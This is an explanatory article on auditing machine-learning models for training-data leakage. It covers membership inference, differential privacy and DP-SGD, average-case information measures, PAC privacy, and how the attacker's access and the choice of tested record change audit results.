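# Privacy auditing of machine-learning models: estimating worst-case leakage of training data

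## Membership inference, differential privacy and what an audit tests

A privacy audit of a machine-learning model is an experiment that measures how much the model, or the procedure that produced it, can reveal about a single record in its training data. The least a model can reveal about a record is that it was in the training data, and this alone can do harm. Trying to work this out from the model is called membership inference. Suppose a hospital trains a dosing model only on the records of patients with one kind of cancer. Anyone who has a neighbour's clinical details and can work out from the model that the neighbour's record was in the training data learns that the neighbour has cancer. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) used a similar example in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, when they extended the problem to trained models.

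Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* that membership can reveal a sensitive fact even when the attacker already holds the record, as it reveals the diagnosis in this example. They add that membership inference is the simplest meaningful attack on privacy and therefore the easiest to test for. A model that leaks membership may also leak more, even the contents of its training data.

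A model can reveal information about people whether or not their records were in its training data. If it learns that a visible trait is correlated with a genetic risk, it exposes everyone with the trait, including people who never shared their data. Shokri and colleagues point out that no useful model can avoid this, because its purpose is to find such patterns. Membership inference isolates the extra risk a person takes on by contributing their record to the training data.

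### The membership game

Researchers formalize membership inference as a game between a challenger, who runs the training, and an attacker. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the game for one step of private training, and it works the same way for a whole training run. The challenger starts with a dataset and one further record, z, and sets a bit b by coin toss. If b = 0, the challenger trains on the dataset alone, and if b = 1, on the dataset with z added. The attacker receives the output, knows both candidate datasets and all the training settings, and guesses b. Researchers deliberately give the attacker this much information because any limit that holds against this attacker also holds against one who knows less.

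Two rates describe how well the attacker does. The true positive rate is the share of runs with b = 1 in which the attacker answers "member", and the false positive rate is the share of runs with b = 0 in which it gives that answer. (The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate.) A single accuracy figure does not show these rates separately. If 1,000 of a million people are in a dataset, an attack with a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 10% flags 500 members and 99,900 non-members. If the false positive rate falls to 0.1%, it flags the same 500 members but only about 1,000 non-members, so about a third of the people it flags are members.

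In the game above, z is one fixed record, and an auditor may choose the most exposed record available. Gaucher and colleagues use a variant in which the target is either a random member of the dataset or a fresh draw from the population. Success in that variant is averaged over members, so an attack can score poorly even if it identifies one particular person every time.

### From genetic statistics to trained models

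Membership inference predates its use on neural networks. Genome-wide association studies search hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome for variants associated with a disease. Many published only the frequency of each variant in the group, partly to mask the individuals. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that publishing only frequencies does not mask individuals.

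Their test compares a person's genotype at each position (Y) with the frequency in the group (M) and the frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry (P). It computes |Y − P| − |Y − M|, which is positive when the person is closer to the group than to the reference population. One position gives almost no information, but each member shifts the group's frequencies slightly towards their own genotype, and these shifts add up over half a million positions. The team checked this on laboratory mixtures of real DNA. In the mixtures of more than 40 people, the test found every contributor with no false positives, even when a contributor had supplied only about 0.1% of the DNA. In two-person mixtures, it also flagged the contributors' relatives.

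A neural network does not output frequencies, and a commercial service may show its customers only predictions. Shokri and colleagues therefore trained "shadow models", which imitated the target but had known training data. They then trained a classifier to tell from a model's confidence scores whether a record was in its training data. When Google's and Amazon's services trained models on 10,000 retail records with default settings, the attack's median accuracy was 94% against Google's and 74% against Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. On hospital discharge records from Texas, its accuracy exceeded 70%.

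Gaucher and colleagues recount that in 2020 Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea proposed using membership inference to audit private training methods by quantifying how much they leak, whereas earlier work had used it only to show that a method was not private. Jagielski and colleagues also found that detectability varies greatly between records, and concluded that an audit should use the most detectable record rather than a random one.

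### Differential privacy as a limit on the attacker

The number in question comes from differential privacy, a definition that Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006. It is a property of a randomised algorithm M, here the training procedure, and not of a dataset or of one finished model. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ (datasets that differ in one record) and every set E of possible outputs,

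Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ mean more privacy. Dong, Roth and Su (2019) point out in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* that the datasets are fixed, so the probabilities come only from the algorithm's randomness. The inequality must hold for every record in every dataset, however unusual. It is therefore a worst-case guarantee, unlike average measures such as mutual information, which is how much one random quantity reveals about another on average.

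Authors define "differ in one record" differently. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016), one dataset contains a record that the other lacks, while Dong and colleagues replace one record with another. According to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a guarantee under one convention often implies one under the other, but only up to a constant factor. An audit must therefore use the same convention as the privacy claim it tests.

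Abadi and colleagues interpret δ as the probability with which the plain ε limit may fail, and prefer it to be smaller than one over the number of records. At that value, an algorithm that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition yet expose about one person per run. Gaussian noise requires a nonzero δ because, for two bell curves of equal width and different centres, the ratio of the probabilities grows without limit in the tails, so no finite ε covers every output. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) gives this as the historical motive for δ.

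The definition turns into a limit on the membership game almost at once. Let D contain z and let D′ lack it, and let E be the set of outputs on which the attacker answers "member". The left-hand probability is then the true positive rate, and the one on the right is the false positive rate:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

The definition also holds with D and D′ exchanged, and for the outputs on which the attacker answers "non-member". That gives the mirror inequality:

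1 − false positive rate ≤ e^ε × false negative rate + δ.

With a false positive rate of 0.1% and δ = 0, an attacker at ε = 1 catches at most 2.72 × 0.1%, or about 0.27% of members, which is little better than guessing. At ε = 8, the first inequality gives an upper bound of 298%, which is above 100% and so sets no limit. The mirror inequality requires a false negative rate of at least 0.03%, so the attacker may catch up to 99.97% of members.

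Values of ε around 8 are common in practice because a smaller ε requires more noise, which lowers accuracy. Modi and colleagues cite results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, where private training reached 60% accuracy at an ε of about 1, and accuracy above 80% required an ε of about 8. Models without privacy protection exceed 99%. A guarantee at ε = 8 rules out very little, and an audit tests whether the actual leakage comes close to what the guarantee allows.

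### Trade-off functions and Gaussian differential privacy

One pair (ε, δ) describes the attacker's options rather coarsely. Dong and colleagues replace it with a whole curve. Let P and Q be the distributions of the algorithm's output without and with the record. The trade-off function T(P, Q) gives, for each false positive rate α, the lowest false negative rate that any test can reach without exceeding α. If the output carries no information about the record, the curve is the straight line 1 − α, which an attacker can match by answering at random. The further the curve sags below that line, the greater the leakage. An algorithm satisfies f-differential privacy if the curve for every neighbouring pair lies on or above a stated curve f. Ordinary differential privacy is the special case

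f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε·α, e^(−ε)·(1 − δ − α)},

where the last two terms are the two inequalities above, solved for the false negative rate.

Gaussian differential privacy needs only one number, μ. Its curve belongs to the task of telling apart, from a single draw, two bell curves of unit variance whose centres lie μ apart:

G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The best test answers "member" whenever the draw exceeds a threshold. A false positive rate of α puts the threshold at Φ⁻¹(1 − α), and G_μ(α) is the chance that a draw from the shifted curve still falls below it. The table sets the verdicts of Dong and colleagues beside the error rates that follow from the formula.

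| μ | Verdict | Error rate when both errors are equal | Highest true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | reasonably private | 40% | 0.5% |
| 1 | borderline private | 31% | 1.8% |
| 3 | basically non-private | 7% | 46% |
| 6 | almost no protection | 0.1% | 99.8% |

Converting a curve into a single (ε, δ) pair loses information. A guarantee of μ = 1 implies an ε of about 4.4 at δ = 0.00001. That pair alone would let an attacker catch up to 8% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the curve allows at most 1.8%.

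Dong and colleagues also prove that computation on an algorithm's output cannot lower the curve. A guarantee against an attacker who watches every training step therefore also holds against one who sees only the finished model or its predictions. A guarantee of μ for one record weakens to kμ for a person who contributes k records.

### One step of DP-SGD

DP-SGD is the standard way to train a neural network privately. It modifies stochastic gradient descent, which fits a network by making many small corrections to its parameters. Companies including Google and Meta have used DP-SGD, and Google recently trained a large language model, VaultGemma, with differential privacy. In Abadi and colleagues' version, each step works as follows.

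1. Sample. Each record enters the batch independently with probability q.
2. Clip. For each record in the batch, compute the gradient g, the vector that shows how the model's error on that record responds to each parameter. If it is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
3. Sum the clipped gradients.
4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Update. Divide by the intended batch size and move the parameters a small way in the opposite direction.

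Clipping ensures that one record shifts the gradient sum by at most C, and the added noise has standard deviation σC. Without clipping, one odd record could have a gradient of any length, and no fixed amount of noise would hide it. If every record took part in every step, releasing the noisy sum once would satisfy Gaussian differential privacy with μ = 1/σ when neighbouring datasets differ by one added or removed record. Sampling strengthens this guarantee because the record is usually not in the batch.

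The division in the last step can also affect privacy, although dividing by a fixed number is harmless. Wang and colleagues observe that several implementations, including versions of Meta's Opacus library, divide by a quantity that depends on dataset or batch size, while the usual proofs cover only the undivided sum. One extra record then slightly changes the scale of the noise in every coordinate, and a large model has many coordinates. The team audited single steps of four published methods on small datasets and measured leakage above the claimed guarantee in all four.

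### True ε, proven upper bound and empirical lower bound

A full training run repeats this step thousands of times, so a guarantee for the whole run must account for the combined privacy loss of all the steps. Abadi and colleagues work through a run of 10,000 steps, each using 1% of the data, with σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001. The best general theorem available at the time gives an ε of about 9.34, while their own accounting method, the moments accountant, gives about 1.26. Both values are upper bounds for the same algorithm, so the lower one reflects a tighter proof rather than less leakage.

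So the leakage itself needs a separate name from anything that people prove or measure about it. The true ε, in the notation of Modi and colleagues, is

ε*(δ) = log sup (Pr[M(D) ∈ E] − δ) / Pr[M(D′) ∈ E],

where "sup" stands for the largest value, or the limit of such values, over all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and all sets of outputs E. For a neural network that search is far too large to carry out. The proven upper bound is an ε that a mathematical analysis guarantees the algorithm does not exceed. The empirical lower bound comes from the same ratio, evaluated only for the datasets, records and attacks that an auditor has actually tried. The largest value over all cases is at least as large as the value in any one case, so the true ε lies between the two bounds, provided that the proof is right, the code does what the proof assumes and the measured rates are accurate.

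One successful attack is enough to refute a privacy claim. Rearranging the first testing inequality, as *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) does, gives

ε ≥ log((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate).

Suppose a developer claims ε = 1 with δ = 0, and an attack catches 10% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The ratio of the two rates is 100, and its natural logarithm is 4.6, which exceeds the claimed ε, so the claim is false. In practice, the auditor estimates these rates from a limited number of trials, so they have to use confidence intervals to allow for chance. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) includes this in the definition of an audit, under which an algorithm violates the claim at the stated confidence if the lower bound on ε exceeds the claimed value. The fault may lie in the proof, in the code or in a mismatch between them, and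 the audit does not show which.

Now suppose the attack catches only 0.2% of members at the same false positive rate. The lower bound is log 2, or about 0.7. This is equally consistent with the developer's claim of 1 and a true ε of 8, because a better attack, a more exposed record or a different dataset might have given a far higher bound. Failed attacks can't prove the claim, since a proof would have to cover every neighbouring pair of datasets and every possible attack. Modi and colleagues faced this problem when they added a filter to DP-SGD that drops unusual records during training. A broad set of existing audits then returned lower bounds close to zero, although the proven upper bound had not changed. They interpret this to mean that either the filtered algorithm leaks less than the theory predicts, or the audits are too weak to detect the leakage.

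Many models have no proven upper bound on leakage. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) note in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* that an audit can still measure leakage in these models, but the resulting lower bound has no proven upper bound to be compared with.

An auditor first decides what the attacker may see and which record to test, often a canary, which is a record planted for the audit. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) sets out the rest as a loop in pseudocode. A random bit determines whether the canary goes into the data, the algorithm runs, and the attack scores how strongly the output points to membership. After many repetitions, the auditor picks a threshold that turns scores into guesses, counts the errors, computes confidence intervals for the error rates and converts them into a lower bound on ε. The auditor then compares that figure with the proven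 bound, if one exists, and judges how informative a low figure is.

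## What average-case information measures can and cannot guarantee

Differential privacy limits the leakage of the most exposed record in the least favourable dataset. Information-theoretic measures instead quantify how much an attacker learns on average. These averages are often easier to keep low, and a small value limits what attackers can achieve. But depending on what is being averaged over, the value can be small even when a few people are completely exposed.

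### Mutual information and attack accuracy

Let X be a secret, such as whether a record was in the training data, and let Y be what the attacker sees, such as the trained model. Before seeing the output, the attacker gives the true value x a probability p(x), and afterwards p(x | y). The log-likelihood gain, log(p(x | y) / p(x)), is positive if the output made the truth look more probable and negative if it misled the attacker. Mutual information is the expected gain over all secrets and outputs:

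I(X; Y) = E[log(p(x | y) / p(x))].

Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats; one bit is about 0.69 nats. An output that reveals the outcome of a fair coin toss carries one bit of information about the toss.

In the membership game, a fair coin b decides whether the record goes into the training data. Let P₁ and P₀ be the distributions of the output with and without the record, and let M be their even mixture, which is what the attacker expects before seeing anything. Then

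I(b; Y) = ½ KL(P₁ ‖ M) + ½ KL(P₀ ‖ M),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the expected logarithm of the ratio between two distributions when the first is the true one. Pinsker's inequality puts each divergence at no less than twice the squared total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Call this distance V for P₁ and P₀. The mixture lies halfway between them, so it is V/2 away from each, and each divergence is at least 2(V/2)² = V²/2. It follows that I ≥ V²/2, or V ≤ √(2I). The best possible attack guesses b correctly with probability ½ + V/2, so

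attack accuracy ≤ ½ + √(I/2), with I in nats.

*Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (Cuff and Yu, 2016) proves the same limit on V and shows that it is nearly the best possible when I is small. At 0.001 nats, no attack can exceed 52.2% accuracy, however much computing power the attacker has. Because the formula uses the square root of I, cutting the information a hundredfold lowers the limit on the attacker's advantage over guessing only tenfold. At 0.5 nats, the formula reaches 100% and no longer limits the attacker.

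Wang, Lin and Fanti (2024) object in *Statistic Maximal Leakage* that mutual information does not account for the probability that an attacker guesses correctly. Suppose a record consists of 1,000 random bits. One mechanism always publishes the first bit, and another publishes the whole record with probability 0.001 and otherwise publishes nothing. Both leak one bit on average, but only the second gives an attacker a realistic chance of obtaining the whole record.

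### Where other measures average and where they take a maximum

Farokhi and Kaafar (2020), in *Modelling and Quantifying Membership Information Leakage in Machine Learning*, use mutual information to measure membership leakage. Their measure is I(θ; z | x, y), where θ is the trained model and z is 1 if the record (x, y) was in the training data and 0 if it was not. Conditioning on (x, y) means that the attacker has the record, but the measure is still an average over records. It also averages over the other records in the training set, because that set is drawn at random from a larger pool.

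Farokhi and Kaafar prove that, under some regularity conditions, this quantity tends to zero as the training set grows, even though their training procedure adds no noise. An attacker who knew all the other records could still train one model with the target and one without it. Comparing both with the released model would reveal whether the target was in the training set, unless rounding had made the two models identical. Farokhi and Kaafar acknowledge that their measure relies on an expectation and that their experiments always contain outliers, and they leave a worst-case version to future work.

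Fisher information measures how strongly the distribution of trained models responds to small changes in the values inside training records, such as a patient's age. In *Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information*, Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten (2021) arrange it in a matrix with one row and one column for every value in the dataset, averaging over the randomness of training. They define the Fisher information loss, η, by requiring that the matrix's largest singular value be at most η². This singular value corresponds to the combination of values that the model reveals most precisely. The Cramér–Rao bound then implies that any unbiased estimate of a training value has a variance of at least 1/η². If η = 0.1 and ages are recorded in years, an unbiased estimate of a patient's age has a standard deviation of at least ten years.

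Hannun and colleagues can compute the Fisher information loss for one person by keeping only that person's block of the Fisher information matrix, so averaging does not hide exposed individuals. This calculation assumes that the attacker knows the rest of the data. The measure is limited because an attacker with good prior knowledge makes biased estimates, which can have lower variance than unbiased ones. When several values are unknown, a biased estimator can also have a smaller total error. In addition, the matrix describes small changes around the actual dataset, whereas membership inference concerns the removal of a whole record.

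Maximal leakage starts from an attacker who has one guess at a secret, and compares the chance of success with and without the output. It takes the largest ratio over everything the attacker might want to know about X, which gives

L = log Σ_y max_x P(y | x).

The formula is easiest to understand when the secret has k equally likely values. Guessing blindly succeeds with probability 1/k. An attacker who sees the output y picks the value x that makes y most probable, and succeeds with probability (1/k) Σ_y max_x P(y | x). Dividing this by 1/k gives the sum in the formula. The formula takes the maximum over secrets but still averages over outputs.

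*Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2022) compares two mechanisms that release information about a secret equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. The first outputs the true value with probability 2/3 and each wrong value with probability 1/6. The second always outputs 1 when the secret is 1, outputs 1 or 2 with equal probability when it is 2, and outputs 2 or 3 with equal probability when it is 3. Both have a maximal leakage of log 2, because both double the chance of guessing the secret correctly, from 1/3 to 2/3. But when the second mechanism outputs 3, which happens with probability 1/6, the secret must be 3.

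Their alternative, pointwise maximal leakage, evaluates one output at a time:

ℓ(y) = log max_x P(x | y) / P(x).

This equals log 2 for every output of the first mechanism, and log 3 for the revealing output of the second. A designer can then limit it for every output, or for all but a fraction δ of them. Saeidian and colleagues found that the limit with δ can fail once someone processes the output further, and they define a stricter version that still holds after such processing.

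| Measure | Averages over | Takes the largest value over |
|---|---|---|
| Membership information | records, the rest of the data, outputs | nothing |
| Fisher information loss | outputs of training on the actual dataset | combinations of small changes to the data |
| Maximal leakage | outputs | values of the secret and what the attacker wants to know about it |
| Pointwise maximal leakage | no outputs, since it evaluates each one separately | values of the secret and what the attacker wants to know about it |

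Both leakage measures depend on what we choose as the secret, X. If X is one person's record, the other records are part of the mechanism's randomness, and P(y | x) averages over them.

### Exposure that an average can hide

Average leakage per person can be tiny even when a few people are fully exposed. For example, a model trained on data from a pool of 1,000,000 records, each included with probability one half, might reveal the membership of 10 records with certainty and nothing about the rest. The total leakage is 10 bits, or a mean of 0.00001 bits per record. An attacker is always right about those 10 records and right half the time about the other 999,990, so the mean accuracy is 50.0005%. Putting the mean information into the bound above gives a limit of about 50.2%. That limit is correct for the mean accuracy, but it does not limit the attacker's accuracy on the 10 exposed records,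 which is 100%.

An average over outputs can hide a disclosure even when only one person is involved. Suppose that with probability 0.0001 a mechanism reveals whether a given record was in the data, and otherwise it outputs nothing. The mutual information is 0.0001 bits and the best attack is 50.005% accurate, yet when the disclosure happens, the attacker learns with certainty whether the record was included. Differential privacy also permits this if δ is at least 0.0001, but the curator can rule it out by lowering δ, a separate setting that a limit on mutual information lacks.

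Averaging over datasets amounts to assuming that the attacker does not know the other records. Suppose 10,000 people each hold an independent fair bit, and a curator publishes the exact sum. One person's bit shifts the sum by at most 1, while the other 9,999 bits make it vary with a standard deviation of about 50. The mutual information between the sum and one person's bit is about 1/(2 × 10,000) nats, or 0.00007 bits, and the best guess from the sum alone is about 50.4% accurate. Because the curator adds no noise, this protection depends entirely on the other bits staying secret. An attacker who knows all 9,999 of them can subtract them from the sum and obtain the remaining bit exactly.

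### Mutual information as a worst-case measure

Cuff and Yu remove the averages over people and datasets while keeping mutual information. Let X_i be one person's record and X_−i all the others. A mechanism satisfies their definition, mutual-information differential privacy, if

sup I(X_i; Y | X_−i) ≤ ε nats,

where the supremum covers every person i and every possible distribution of the data. Because it takes the largest value over people, ten exposed records can no longer vanish among a million. Conditioning on X_−i gives the attacker everyone else's data, so the published sum fails the test by a wide margin. The maximum over distributions is necessary because a favourable distribution could make the vulnerable datasets rare.

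Their main theorem shows that this definition is weaker than ε-differential privacy, the form with δ = 0, and at least as strong as (ε, δ)-differential privacy. ε-differential privacy keeps the conditional mutual information below the smaller of ε and ε² nats, and a limit of ε nats on that information implies (0, √(2ε))-differential privacy. The second result follows from the accuracy bound. If a fair coin toss decides between two neighbouring datasets, which differ only in the value of one record, then every other record is fixed and the output can carry at most ε nats about the coin. By the earlier derivation, the distance between the two output distributions is therefore at most √(2ε).

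The weakness in the examples about people and datasets therefore comes from averaging, not from mutual information itself. Cuff and Yu's definition still averages over outputs, so it does not imply ε-differential privacy for any finite ε. The conversion through √(2ε) also requires a very small limit on mutual information, 5 × 10⁻¹³ nats for a δ of one in a million.

(ε, δ)-differential privacy does not always limit mutual information. A mechanism that publishes a record with probability δ satisfies the definition at that δ, but if the record can take N equally likely values, the mechanism leaks δ log N, which grows as records become more detailed. If the number of possible records or possible outputs is bounded, differential privacy and a limit on mutual information are equivalent in the sense that a strong enough guarantee of either kind implies any desired level of the other.

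An attacker who knows less about everyone else's data can sometimes learn more from the output than one who already knows all of it. Cuff and Yu consider a database in which every entry is the same random bit, and a curator publishes the mean with enough noise to satisfy differential privacy. With many entries the noise is negligible, so the output reveals the shared bit and therefore every entry. An attacker who already knew the other entries learns nothing new, so the mutual information conditioned on those entries is zero. Differential privacy permits this disclosure because the output would have been almost the same without any one person's record.

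The definition also gives weaker protection to someone who contributes several records. Cuff and Yu construct a mechanism on two records that leaks very little about either one when the other is known, but can leak an unlimited amount about the pair. Under ordinary differential privacy, the guarantee for a pair follows from the guarantee for one record.

### PAC privacy and the case for average measures

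PAC ("probably approximately correct") privacy, introduced by Hanshen Xiao and Srinivas Devadas in 2023, deliberately averages over datasets and makes the distribution explicit. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (Battiston, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses this framework to protect answers to database queries. The curator forms subsets of the data so that each record belongs to exactly half of them, then picks one at random as the secret S. To release a number f(S), the curator computes f on every subset, measures the variance of the results and adds Gaussian noise with variance Var[f(S)]/(2B). The output then carries at most B nats of information about S.

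This budget limits total information, so it does not shrink as the number of people grows. Whether one person's record is in the chosen subset depends only on the secret S, and the output cannot contain more information about part of S than about all of it, so every record has the same limit of B nats. Revealing even one membership with certainty conveys a full bit, or 0.69 nats, so the model that revealed ten people's membership would exceed any budget below that amount.

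The limit also covers every attack. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, let p₀ be the attacker's best chance of success before seeing the output, and p the chance afterwards. For any goal whatever,

p log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ I(S; Y).

In membership inference, an attacker who guesses is right 50% of the time (p₀). Mutual information of 0.25 nats limits the attacker's accuracy to about 84%, and 2⁻¹⁰ nats (roughly 0.001) limits it to 52.21%. The limit is lower for harder goals, so at 0.25 nats an attacker trying to identify the correct subset out of 128 succeeds at most 13% of the time.

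PAC privacy can also require less noise than differential privacy. Differential privacy sets its noise by the largest effect that any one record could have on the output. No one can compute that effect tightly for a neural network, which is why DP-SGD clips gradients. PAC privacy measures how much the output actually varies across the subsets. Classifiers trained on different halves of a dataset usually predict the same label, and where they all agree, the variance is zero and no noise is needed.

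Zhu and colleagues used this to answer queries to an image classifier. On CIFAR-10 they reached 87.79% accuracy with a budget of 2⁻³² nats per query. After a million queries the total is 0.00023 nats, which limits the success rate of membership inference to 51.08%. The classifier is far more accurate than DP-SGD on the same images at an ε of about 1, but DP-SGD protects the model's weights, whereas this system releases only predictions. They also used 210,000 of the private predictions to label public images, then trained a second model on those images. Anyone may query this second model without limit. Its accuracy was 91.86%, with the success rate of membership inference limited to 50.49%.

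The total leakage over many queries can exceed the sum of the budgets for each query. Cuff and Yu give an example in which one output is an encrypted record and the next is the key, so that neither reveals anything on its own but together they reveal the record. To limit this, Zhu and colleagues have the curator track what an attacker could have inferred so far about the chosen subset and recalculate the noise before every answer. They prove that the total leakage then grows only in proportion to the number of queries, even if the attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers.

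Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) extended the method to text in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*. They trained 128 variants of the small language model GPT-2, each on half of about 2,000 Wikipedia articles, and had the variants vote on every next token (a word or part of a word). When each variant voted for its most probable token, all 128 agreed at 83% of positions. The system leaked about 17% of the information its budget allowed. They also compared the system with PMixED, a differentially private method for the same task, with both set to limit membership inference to 73%. Their system kept 98% of the accuracy that its private data could add to the public model, while PMixED kept at most 56%, and at most 3% over a million tokens.

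The reduction in noise depends on the output being stable, and for simple statistics PAC privacy can need more noise than differential privacy. Suppose 5,000 people in a database have some condition, and each has an independent 50% chance of being in the secret subset. The number who are in the subset has a variance of 1,250. With a budget of a quarter of a nat, the PAC formula adds noise with a variance of 2,500, or a standard deviation of 50. Differential privacy with the same cap on attack accuracy, at an ε of about 1.6, needs noise with a standard deviation below 1, because one person changes the count by at most 1. Differential privacy also protects against an attacker who knows everyone else's membership. PAC privacy needs more noise here because its budget covers all information about the subset, including its size, which is harmless to any one person.

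### Rare disclosures and undeclared attackers

A limit on average information leakage still allows rare, severe leaks. Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025) acknowledge this limitation in *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier*, which develops a variant of PAC privacy that wastes less of the budget. A mechanism that publishes a whole record with probability p leaks p times the record's entropy, so a curator with a budget of β nats could publish the record with probability β divided by its entropy. The log-likelihood gain in that event can be arbitrarily large, because publishing a rarer record reveals more. However, no finite budget allows the exact disclosure of a continuous value, for which the gain is infinite. Zhang and Vorobeychik regard the two frameworks as complementary.

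Two guarantees can cap attack accuracy at the same level and still allow different worst-case disclosures. Zhu and colleagues equate their million-query limit of 51.08% on attack accuracy with an ε of 0.04 and a δ of 0.00001, which give about the same limit. But a mechanism could publish one person's membership with probability 1 in 3,000 and stay within the budget of 0.00023 nats, whereas the differential privacy guarantee allows such a disclosure with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000. Nothing suggests that their classifier behaves like this, but the budget alone does not rule it out.

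PAC privacy also protects only the secret that the curator declares. With 128 subsets, an attacker who knows whether a dozen other records are in the chosen subset can usually identify the subset, and therefore everyone's membership, before seeing any output. The limit on attack accuracy assumes that the attacker starts with a 50% chance of guessing membership correctly, but this attacker's chance is already close to 100%.

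Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani forced the 64 variants whose training data contained a canary to reproduce one of its tokens on cue, then let all the variants vote. Without noise, the output revealed almost perfectly whether the canary was in the chosen subset. With a budget of 2⁻¹⁶ nats per token, the output revealed nothing detectable about this, but the system still produced the canary's token about half the time, whether or not the canary was in the subset. The researchers conclude that limiting inference does not prevent a model from repeating content. No variant had voted for the token before the researchers forced it to, so anyone who saw the token could also infer that the canary was somewhere in the collection. PAC privacy does not prevent this inference because it hides only which half of the collection is in use, though most people would want to hide that their record is in the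 collection at all.

### What an audit adds

An auditor can test an information bound directly, because an attack that reliably exceeds the proven accuracy limit refutes the bound. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani attacked their system using the curator's record of what an attacker could infer, which is more information than any user would have. They found no significant violation in 24 combinations of budget and text length.

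An audit can also measure the leakage of a single record, which an average can hide, by giving the attacker all the other records and reporting true and false positives separately. The published sum of 10,000 bits fails this audit, although its average leakage is tiny. The model that exposes ten people in a million fails if the auditor tests one of those ten, but a random sample of 1,000 records has only a 1% chance of including any of them.

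Rare outputs are much harder to detect. If training has a 0.0001 probability of revealing a record, an auditor needs about 30,000 training runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. No audit of a large model uses close to that many runs, so protection against such an event requires a proof that either has a sufficiently small δ or limits what every output can reveal.

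## Choosing what the attacker sees and which record to test

Audits of the same training method can give an empirical lower bound on ε near zero or close to the proven upper bound, depending on what the attacker may see and which record they look for. The auditor has to choose both before the first training run, along with the unit of data that the privacy claim protects, because a reported ε means little without them.

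### Levels of access

Differential privacy limits what an algorithm's output reveals, so the auditor must first decide what counts as output. It can range from the label the finished model gives to one query to the full history of the model's weights. Modi and colleagues point out that authors use "white-box" and "black-box" inconsistently, so an audit should list exactly what the attacker receives.

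| What the attacker sees | Where this happens |
|---|---|
| Predicted labels | a service that returns only a decision |
| Confidence scores | a prediction service that returns a probability for each answer |
| Final weights | a model that anyone can download |
| Several released models | a product that its developer keeps retraining |
| Every noisy update | federated learning, where participants train a shared model and exchange updates |

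Predicted labels alone can reveal a lot. HAMP, a defence without a proven guarantee, trains a model to be less confident and replaces its confidence scores with uninformative ones, but leaves the predicted label unchanged. Modi and colleagues reproduced an attack on HAMP that Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr published in 2024. The attack uses canaries with wrong labels, which a model is unlikely to predict unless it has memorised them. The attacker submits 18 flipped and shifted copies of each canary and records how often the model predicts the canary's wrong label. The attack identified 28.5% of the canaries at a false positive rate of 0.1%. An audit that relied on confidence scores could have missed this leakage.

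### Six attackers against DP-SGD

The standard proof for DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees every update and controls the data and even the gradients. In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) measured how much each of these powers matters. They ran six attacks, most of them 1,000 times, on models trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 photographs and shopping histories (Purchase).

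1. API access. The attacker sees only confidence scores and looks for a random record. They answer "member" if the model's loss, its error on that record, is low. On CIFAR-10 with a proven ε of 4, the lower bound was 0.31.
2. Static poisoning. The attacker designs the record. They train models of their own and alter an image until those models get it badly wrong, so that a model trained on it has to change noticeably. They still use only the final model's loss. The bounds rose on every dataset, to within roughly a factor of ten of the proven ε.
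3. Intermediate models. The attacker also sees the model at every step of training, and uses the record's average or highest loss. On Purchase with a proven ε of 2, the bound was 0.25, only slightly better than with the final model alone.
4. Adaptive poisoning. The attacker swaps the planted record for a new one at each step, designed against the current model. The bound on Purchase rose to 0.37.
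5. Gradient attack. The attacker inserts a gradient directly, without any record behind it. They spread its full length over parameters that barely move during training, pushing them alternately up and down, and then look for this pattern in the weights. At a proven ε of 1, the bound was 0.3.
6. Dataset attack. The attacker also chooses all the other records, and labels them with the untrained model's own predictions so that they produce almost no gradient. They set the learning rate to zero so that the model never changes. At a proven ε of 4, the bound was 3.6.

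These examples come from different datasets and privacy settings, so they show only roughly how much each power adds. On MNIST, Nasr and colleagues compared all six attackers at the same proven ε of 2. The API attack did no better than chance, while the dataset attack gave an estimated ε close to 2.

The number of trials also affects these results. In the CIFAR-10 example, the API attack had a true positive rate of 1.7% and a false positive rate of 0.2%. These rates alone would give a bound of log(1.7/0.2), or about 2.1, but allowing for chance reduced it to 0.31. Even an attack that succeeded in all 1,000 trials would give a bound of only 5.6.

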